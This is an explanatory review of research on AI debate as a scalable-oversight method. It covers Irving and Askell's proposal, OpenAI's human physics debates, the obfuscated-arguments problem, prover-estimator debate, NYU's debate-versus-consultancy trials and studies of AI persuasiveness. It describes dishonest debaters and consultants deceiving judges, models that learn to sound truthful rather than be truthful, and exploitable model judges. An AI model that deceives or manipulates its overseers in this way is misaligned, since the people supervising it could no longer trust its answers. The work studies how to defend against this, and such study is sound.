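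The two filters affect the results differently. The human filter, like ARC Prize's, raises the human score. Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Even with this help, they scored below the leading models, although the models also answered the variants. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right in only about 21 percent of families, so it would be wrong to compare the models' 85.8 percent with an assumed human score of 100.

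The model filter is fairly mild, because it removes only questions that the five panel models answered correctly in all 20 tries. A question that each model misses 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of getting in. But the exam contains a higher share of troublesome questions than everyday use would, so a score of 92.4 percent doesn't mean GPT-6.2 Astra is unreliable on 7.6 percent of simple tasks. The filter also favours questions that models answer inconsistently, which probably widens the gap between the single-try and strict scores. The filter can't have created the gap in newer models, since they could have answered every question correctly.

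Comparisons between companies are less reliable. The panel had two Google models, two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, all older than the current leaders. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, as the RoBERTa results suggest they might, the exam could be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. On the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 12 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by almost 19. The panel may explain little of these gaps, but Google could check by recording which models missed each seed question and comparing the rankings on those subsets.

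Google is collecting more questions until December 15. Members of the public can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, for a share of $50,000 in prizes. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam, which may then be hardest for whichever models the entrants tried to defeat.

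## People arguing in place of AI debaters, 2018 to 2020

Around the time that people were writing Adversarial NLI questions to attack existing models, researchers at OpenAI began asking people to play AI systems that nobody could build yet. These systems would argue with each other in front of a human judge, and the researchers wanted to know whether the judge could tell which one was right.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to check. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing. A person reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems improve by debating each other, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. Training rewards only winning, but the three researchers hoped that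 telling the truth would be the best way to win, because a false answer would have a weakness that the opponent could point out to win the debate.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has to follow this exchange but doesn't have to come up with the passport problem.

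In principle, a short debate can also settle a very long argument. Suppose an answer rests on a calculation of a million steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds (2²⁰ is slightly over a million), the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This works only if the honest debater always knows which half to choose.

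How well debate works also depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and biases. A careful judge could reach conclusions they would not have reached alone, but a biased judge would teach the debaters to exploit the bias.

### Replacing both debaters

Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take both AI roles. This resembles a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the machine, except that here everyone knows about the substitution. One person argues for the right answer, another for a wrong one, and a third judges. A task has to meet several conditions for the result to be informative:

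| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise they can't score the judge |
| A false answer is plausible | Otherwise the honest debater wins however weak the judge is |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could answer without them |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one debater can write it out and ignore the other |
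| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that the judge can't see |
| Only the arguments give the liar away | An AI may lie without a person's hesitation or tone of voice |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Small samples can't separate the many possible sets of rules |

Irving and Askell also wanted tasks that test a known bias or resemble real uses of AI, where possible. Some of these aims conflict. For example, people who know enough to debate a serious scientific question may not be able to lie about it convincingly.

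They had already built a website for one simple game. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One debater names the correct animal and the other names the wrong one. They argue in words and draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees only the outlines of the rectangles. At the end, each debater can show the judge a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate they can't lie about.

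In their published example, the honest debater pointed out a dog's floppy ear. The liar said it was a cat's pointed ear, sticking out from behind some bricks. The honest debater replied that there would then be an edge inside a certain rectangle, but the whole rectangle was one colour, and the liar resigned.

The honest debater won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust this result. A judge could ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player only has to look, while the liar has to quickly make up an animal whose details are consistent. People find that hard, but an AI system might not, so catching a human liar this way would not show whether honesty wins between machines.

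They also tried debates between experts on whether two classes of computing problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly using random numbers, with a small chance of error. To hide any signs of lying, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to other laypeople. Even the layperson in the room chose the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what that layperson was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

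In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that quantum computers can quickly solve a standard logic problem, which most experts believe they cannot do. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. The honest debater pressed the liar to define one step of the supposed method exactly, then used the Wikipedia sentence to argue that this step broke the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Every judge identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offer this transcript as an illustration and warn against treating it as data.

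### Why an honest win is weak evidence

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters picked at random can't answer this question, since honest players might win every game only because nobody has yet found a dishonest strategy that works. Researchers can train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the best, but a better strategy might still exist.

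Experts may be especially bad at lying, since few outside law, politics and philosophy have practised building a consistent story that they know to be false, and some may not want to. If this handicap affects only the dishonest side, honest debaters will win too often. Irving and Askell therefore worried most that experiments would make a training method look safe when it was not. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, and so more valuable.

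The researchers hoped that comparisons between sets of rules would hold up better than success rates, because one format might remain better than another even with much stronger debaters. This seems reasonable for a rule that stops an obvious trick. But a rule that made both players list details for 15 seconds would also do well in a comparison among people, and might be useless against machines.

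### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which human experts stood in for highly capable AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they first planned to show transcripts to many online workers. They would compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no argument, or only one explanation, which might be right or wrong.

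The workers tended to rush, but smart, motivated judges were also unreliable, even when they could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The team stopped looking for small improvements and set a target of judges choosing the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, after no more than ten minutes.

A high target for judges' accuracy lets researchers reject a bad debate format after relatively few debates. If judges were right 90 percent of the time, they would give five or more wrong verdicts in 20 debates only about 4 percent of the time. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 50 to 55 percent would take hundreds of debates.

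The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader must say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water.

Barnes and colleagues wanted puzzles that the debaters understood fully but that attentive judges often got wrong. In general, they looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They dropped a puzzle about slinky springs because nobody on the team could explain what the videos showed. Several others caused trouble because the team found a reasonable case for a different answer while preparing the dishonest argument.

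This selection filter over-represents failures, so even a careful count of wrong verdicts would not show how often debate fails on ordinary questions. Barnes and colleagues published no such count. They described how particular debates went wrong, most commonly through evasion. In one debate, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest player pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which questions were still unanswered, and the debaters kept repeating their best points.

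The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both players supported their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round, which had the narrowest subject, won the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue.

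Short claims made it easier to shift definitions, however. In a puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub, the dishonest player argued roughly as follows: when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that something pushes aside. "The iceberg" could mean two things:

- If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill, because the ice is taking up room that the air used to fill.
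- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

The dishonest player used the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the claim about spilling. The honest player could try to explain the switch, but short explanations did not work reliably.

### Questioning a copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen anything said after the statement, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the claim now under attack.

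Suppose the honest player asks several copies whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they all give the same answer, the honest player attacks the claim that this answer makes false. If they disagree, the judge can see the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless a player quotes it.

In a simpler example, a dishonest player says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The player splits the total into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, the player has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, its only prime is 7. A copy has to pick one meaning before it knows which step the opponent will attack.

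People are awkward stand-ins here because nobody can copy a person the way a computer can copy an AI debater. The first of the team's two workarounds lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer take the debate back to the original statement. The opponent then commits to an answer, and they replay from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever.

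The second workaround, untested when Barnes and colleagues described it, gives each debater a partner outside the room. If one debater suspects that the opponent has changed a definition, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate.

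A commenter on the post pointed out a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50 percent chance of convincing the judge should challenge immediately, whether or not anyone has changed a definition. A later version avoided the guessing by having the outside partner answer the cross-examination questions directly.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination didn't help with the harder problem of arguments that seem wrong but contain no mistake the debater can find. Barnes once argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction the streams had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one stream would go farther. She was fairly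 sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

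They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that this is false but can't say which range to search, because being able to do so at every split would amount to factoring the number.

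Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the list of ranges would be much harder to find than a mistake in the proof that the number isn't prime. In their physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike than they do in this example.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and the judge checks *k* steps at random. The judge finds the flaw with probability *k* / 100, so a 90 percent chance requires checking 90 steps. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could lead the judge to it in at most seven rounds by repeatedly halving the argument and choosing the half that contains the false step. A debater who guessed which half to choose each time would reach the false step in about one debate in a hundred.

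The judge learns very little from finding that steps are correct. If the judge initially thinks that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, and then finds ten random steps correct, the chance of a flaw falls only from 50 to 47 percent (0.9 / 1.9). Flaws are much easier to find when an argument has many of them. If 10 of the 100 steps were false, checking 20 at random would find at least one of them about 90 percent of the time.

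Honest arguments can also be long, so distrusting every long argument would not solve the problem. When Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest physics arguments, they had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 60 independent claims should be only about 55 percent sure that all of them are true (0.99⁶⁰).

### Which failures carry over to machines

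Careless judging probably does not explain these results. The team introduced a screening test after judges hired online did poor work. Candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who knew enough physics to judge without the debate.

Whether a failure in a debate between people would also occur with AI debaters depends on who failed. In the debate about P and BPP, the honest expert didn't notice that the judge had misunderstood the question, and a more perceptive AI might have. The iceberg trick is more likely to work in an AI debate, because an AI debater could use the same words.

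An honest AI might find flaws in an obfuscated argument that human experts miss, but its opponent would be just as capable and could build a larger argument. A person or machine that can't factor RSA-2048 can't reliably choose the right range. The failure should therefore persist as long as the two sides are evenly matched and there are flaws neither can find.

A success would have been harder to extend to AI. Barnes and colleagues write that even after a positive result, it would be very hard to become confident that a debate format would work with better-than-human debaters.

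The experiments are good evidence that this kind of debate can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The team had not systematically asked other physicists to look for the hidden flaws. In a 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover scores more for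 exposing a larger error but loses points for getting the error's direction wrong.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. In a simplified one-round version, the prover picks a subclaim and says that the estimate is too low. This is correct 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 each time. In the remaining case, the subclaim is false and the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

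0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover can't exploit a flaw that it can't find either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, with limited extra computation, the estimator can always give probabilities that the prover can't usefully distinguish from the truth. But their bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 4,096 for 4 subclaims and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so a real debate would have to use a few subclaims at a time over several rounds.

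An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would require fatal flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 20 percent, even if the errors tend to occur together. For a proof with 100 indispensable steps, ρ is 100, so the conclusion can be certainly false even when each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, as in the obfuscated argument above.

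The method therefore rejects true claims for which the prover has only fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say it remains open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The definition of stability also needed correcting because the first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers, now coauthors, found and fixed.

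Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Stability excludes arguments in which every step is essential, and the honest physics arguments were often close to being of that kind. Irving added that the two AIs must have similar knowledge and abilities, since a much stronger prover might hide things the estimator couldn't anticipate.

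The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, debate questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Before training, the estimator sometimes didn't produce a valid probability. The experiment suggests that a good theoretical solution may be hard to learn, but it is weak evidence about much stronger models.

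### A few minutes on one piece of a problem

Debate is a variant of iterated amplification, a training proposal in which people break hard questions into easier ones and models learn from the results. Both proposals work only if small pieces of reasoning make sense without the whole problem in view. The research organisation Ought called this idea factored cognition and tested it by giving each person a few minutes to work on one piece of a task. Each person stood in for a single call to a model.

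In late 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds to answer each piece of a question or split it into smaller questions for others. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the time limit had caused unnecessary panic and that limiting how much text people could read and write might work better.

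Ought also ran a relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. Ought had no solo scores for comparison, so it couldn't tell how much of the failure came from splitting up the work. Some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone with any amount of time, and many of the problems received only a few turns.

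A third trial, by Ought (2020), was closer to debate. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step of this argument. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges, taken together, rated every step as likely valid.

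The trial produced 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and its best settings, Ought accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones, but it chose those settings after seeing the results. Under another reasonable setting, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true, and Ought called the method brittle.

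Some of the errors came from the rules and the answer key. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were adults, but no short quotation did, and the second expert could reply only with quotations. In one analysis of nine claims that were labeled false but that the judges had accepted, Ought decided that three were not necessarily false.

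The slow pace of these trials is weak evidence about AI. A model can read a page of notes in seconds and make thousands of calls, whereas Ought's volunteers spent much of their time working out what the previous person had meant. The film reviews are more relevant, because even a fast reader who sees only the chosen quotations is missing the rest of the review.

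## Student debaters as a proxy for stronger AI

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest test so far of debate with people in the AI roles. It reports how often judges reached the right verdict, which Barnes and colleagues did not count in their physics debates. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, who all served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

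The debates were about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. General knowledge is little help with invented stories. In 91 percent of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being correct.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that needed just a sentence or two of context, because one quotation could have settled them. Of the four answers to each question, they kept the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

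In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried human debates of one or two turns on the same test and found no benefit. Their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have relied less on the arguments. Michael and colleagues withheld the story from judges and let each debate run for as long as the judge wanted.

### The rules of a session

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and gives a probability for each.
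2. The two debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities. The debaters then reply in turn.
4. This repeats until the judge ends the debate. The last probabilities are the verdict.

A debater can write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The website highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words are in the story, but anything else the debater writes may be a lie.

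Some of the rules hide clues that can give away a human liar but might not give away an AI. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw the latest speeches only when both were ready. Participants didn't learn who else was in the debate until they had filled in a feedback form. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

Michael and colleagues also assigned the sides, whereas debaters in the original 2018 proposal chose their own answers. Under that proposal, judges were to vote against anyone they caught lying. The researchers dropped this rule because debaters assigned the correct answer sometimes misread the story, and at least one of them lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

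Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice, then stops with 90 percent on one answer. If that answer is right, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.1, or −0.25. If it is wrong, the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.1, or −3.42.

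Under this rule, overstating confidence lowers a judge's average score. A judge with a 90 percent chance of being right averages −0.57 by reporting 90 percent and −0.78 by reporting 99 percent. The turn penalty exists because debaters could otherwise keep quoting until the judge had read most of the story. It is small enough that another round is worthwhile for a judge at 90 percent even if it justifies raising that confidence only to 92 percent.

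One published debate is about a Russian spy called Pashkov, who sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The honest debater said Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The dishonest debater said Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. After one round, the judge gave the right answer a 30 percent probability. The honest debater later quoted a scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and pointed out that it takes place after the sale. By the end of the debate, the judge had raised the probability of the right answer to 99 percent.

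### Debate against consultancy

To test whether the opponent helps, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single consultant who has read the story. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and can write twice as much per turn as a debater. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to the Pashkov question, another judge did not reach the right one.

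Consultancy is a deliberately harsh model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the AI may learn to sound truthful instead of being truthful.

Michael and colleagues ran both formats with people and with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, always with a human judge:

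| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. If the judges had been right in one more of the 96 consultancies, the result would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold. Many sessions also shared a story or a question, so they were not fully independent.

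Debate also did better on other measures. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5 percent on average compared with 5.8 percent. Judges' stated confidence was closer to their real accuracy in debates.

Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores considerably. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1, and the average judge did worse than that in every condition except human debate. Judges in human consultancies were right 74 percent of the time. If they had reported 74 percent confidence each time, they would have averaged about −0.83 before a turn penalty of at most about 0.2. They actually averaged −1.24, which means they were very sure of some wrong answers.

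The consultants who argued for the wrong answer caused most of those errors, deceiving the judge 40 percent of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges were right in about 88 percent of sessions with an honest one.

In feedback sessions, participants shared what had worked. If a judge asked for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant could say that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask for more of the text around particular quotations, or for random passages, and to make the consultant explain them.

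### Where the verdicts went wrong

The researchers went through every human session in which the judge was wrong and labelled the causes. They published percentages, which correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One session can have several causes:

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
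| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Faulty question or plainly wrong key | 3 | 1 |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

In two more debates, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. A rule requiring the judge to wait one more round in such cases would be easy to add.

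Based on this table, Michael and colleagues expect debate to become more useful as AI gets better at arguing. The most common fault was an honest debater overlooking evidence in debates, and a liar successfully hiding it in consultancies. Greater skill should make the first less frequent and the second more frequent. The accuracy figures follow the same pattern, rising from 78 to 84 percent in debate and falling from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy when skilled people replaced GPT-4.

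### From GPT-4 to students to stronger AI

Two skill levels are very few for a trend, and the results at these two are not clearly different. Neither six-point change is statistically significant. The two changes differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 8, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven.

GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. In debates, 35 percent of the text it quoted was repetition, compared with 3 percent for people. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, so it was an unusual liar. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent if it argued for the right one. They found that asking it to summarise the whole story could give the answer away. A model trained to win arguments would presumably not make that mistake, so the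 difference between GPT-4 and the students may be a poor guide to the difference between the students and a stronger AI.

Human debates began in February 2023, consultancies in June and sessions with GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed as people became available. Judges had therefore practised on human debates for months before their first consultancy. That could have made them better judges in general, but they were still learning how to question a single expert. The difference between human debate and consultancy remained significant after adjusting for who was judging (*p* = 0.049), but the adjustment does not account for who was arguing or for practice at a particular format.

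The most serious weakness concerns the dishonest debaters. Irving and Askell had warned that people might be bad at lying. Using debate team members is a sensible response, since they regularly defend positions they didn't choose. But the error analysis covers only the 24 debates that the honest side lost. It counts the opportunities honest debaters missed but not any that dishonest debaters missed in the other 130. Better debaters would make fewer mistakes on both sides, and these data don't show which side would gain more.

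Michael and colleagues acknowledge that finding a liar's mistakes is hard, because someone would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have answered it. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but in a dispute about a story, a debater can often quote the passage that matters.

### What the instructions and the answer key fixed

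Michael and colleagues estimated that the most accurate possible judge would score about 92.5 percent, only 8.5 points above the actual result. They couldn't use the scores of the people who had tested the QuALITY questions with unlimited time as this human ceiling, because the filter kept only questions that all of those people had answered correctly, which fixes their score at 100 percent.

Instead, they asked the debaters after each debate to rate how correct the keyed answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten percent of the ratings were 3, meaning both answers were equally defensible, and another 3 percent were 1 or 2. If each 3 counts as half a correct answer, the keyed answers were correct about 92 percent of the time by these ratings.

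The ceiling therefore depends on the opinions of people who had just argued for one of the answers, half of them for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues point out that it could also be too low, because a participant can sometimes guess the answer in the key even when that answer is wrong.

Judges were instructed to decide which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and participants knew how the questions had been written. This made scoring possible, but some debates were partly about what the writer had in mind. A person who asks an AI system an ambiguous question has their own reasons for asking, and no answer has been marked as correct in advance.

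Consultancy's 74 percent owes even more to an instruction, the one that made consultants lie half the time. If judges are right 60 percent of the time with dishonest consultants and 88 percent with honest ones, and a share *q* of consultants are honest, then overall accuracy is

0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

This gives 74 percent when *q* is 0.5 and 84 percent, the same as debate, when *q* is about 0.86. The *q* needed to match debate could be higher, because judges who knew that consultants were usually honest might trust the liars more. The size of debate's advantage depends on how often a lone AI adviser would argue for something false, which the experiment did not measure. But the comparison isn't circular, because no instruction determined whether judges would believe the lies.

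Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the requirement to lie. In their tests on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model proposed its own answer and defended it to a weaker model acting as judge. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer. So a critic can be useful even when nobody has told the first model to lie, provided the critic can notice something the judge would miss.

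### When models could argue for themselves

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate in front of human and model judges, again about stories that the judge couldn't see. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that human judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges' accuracy also rose as the debaters became better at winning. This supports the 2023 forecast better than the original data did, because Khan and colleagues tested debaters at several levels of strength.

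They found the opposite trend for consultancy, but their model judge was exceptionally easy to exploit because it believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Michael and others then trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

Debate produced weaker results when the judge could see everything the debaters could. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weaker models as judges. Elasky and colleagues report that the gains over consultancy were smaller on those tasks, and that debate's advantage on QuALITY also shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the students' success probably came from quoting the passage to a judge who couldn't read it. A future AI system's advantage over its overseer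 might instead be better reasoning, in which case an opponent who can supply missing text would be less useful.

Researchers could also check whether models, like people, have difficulty arguing for something they don't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models and kept the 145 on which each model gave stable answers. The models then debated each other from both sides, with a fifth model as judge. All four were more persuasive when defending their own stated views. Yet when a sixth model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

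Those questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show that the judge chose correctly. The judge also picked the same side in about 85 percent of repeated trials of a question, regardless of who was arguing. Still, the models' disadvantage when arguing against their own views suggests that models, like people, can lie reluctantly or clumsily. Developers train today's models to be honest, and the disadvantage might disappear in a model trained only to win.

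### Skilled people are no longer the top of the range

The students were supposed to represent an AI that argues better than GPT-4. Models have since caught up with people like them. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2 percent of them and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models had a clear lead over people. In their experiments, a person or an AI system chatted by text with someone and tried to change their attitude on an issue. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI, and they included 56 elite debaters, some from world championships. The researchers then gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them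 and see what it would have said at key moments. These debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 percentage points.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters' messages averaged 59 words and took almost two minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

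Michael and colleagues' rules already impose a similar limit. A debater gets 750 characters per turn, perhaps 130 words, and gains nothing by writing quickly. Under those rules, skilled students may still be a reasonable proxy for the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They are a poor proxy for an AI adviser in an ordinary chat, which can write at any length.

The persuaders had no opponent, so they were more like consultants than debaters. Their listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. The students' 40 percent success rate as dishonest consultants is therefore best read as a lower bound on how often a capable AI liar could succeed in the same position. The 84 percent in debate is neither a lower nor an upper bound for stronger AI, because a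 stronger liar would face a stronger opponent.

### Models in the judge's seat

Models can now argue for themselves, but training one through debate takes far more verdicts than human judges can give, so developers use a second model as the judge. This reverses the earlier substitution of students for models, because a model now stands in for the person who is supposed to supervise models.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in short written debates. Judges chose a statement, read a debate, and chose again.

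The study involved 507 people in five experiments, but the main result comes from one of them. Accuracy there rose from 41.3 percent (38 correct answers from 92 people) to 57.6 percent (53 correct). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3 percent (41 correct out of 80) to 48.8 percent (39 correct).

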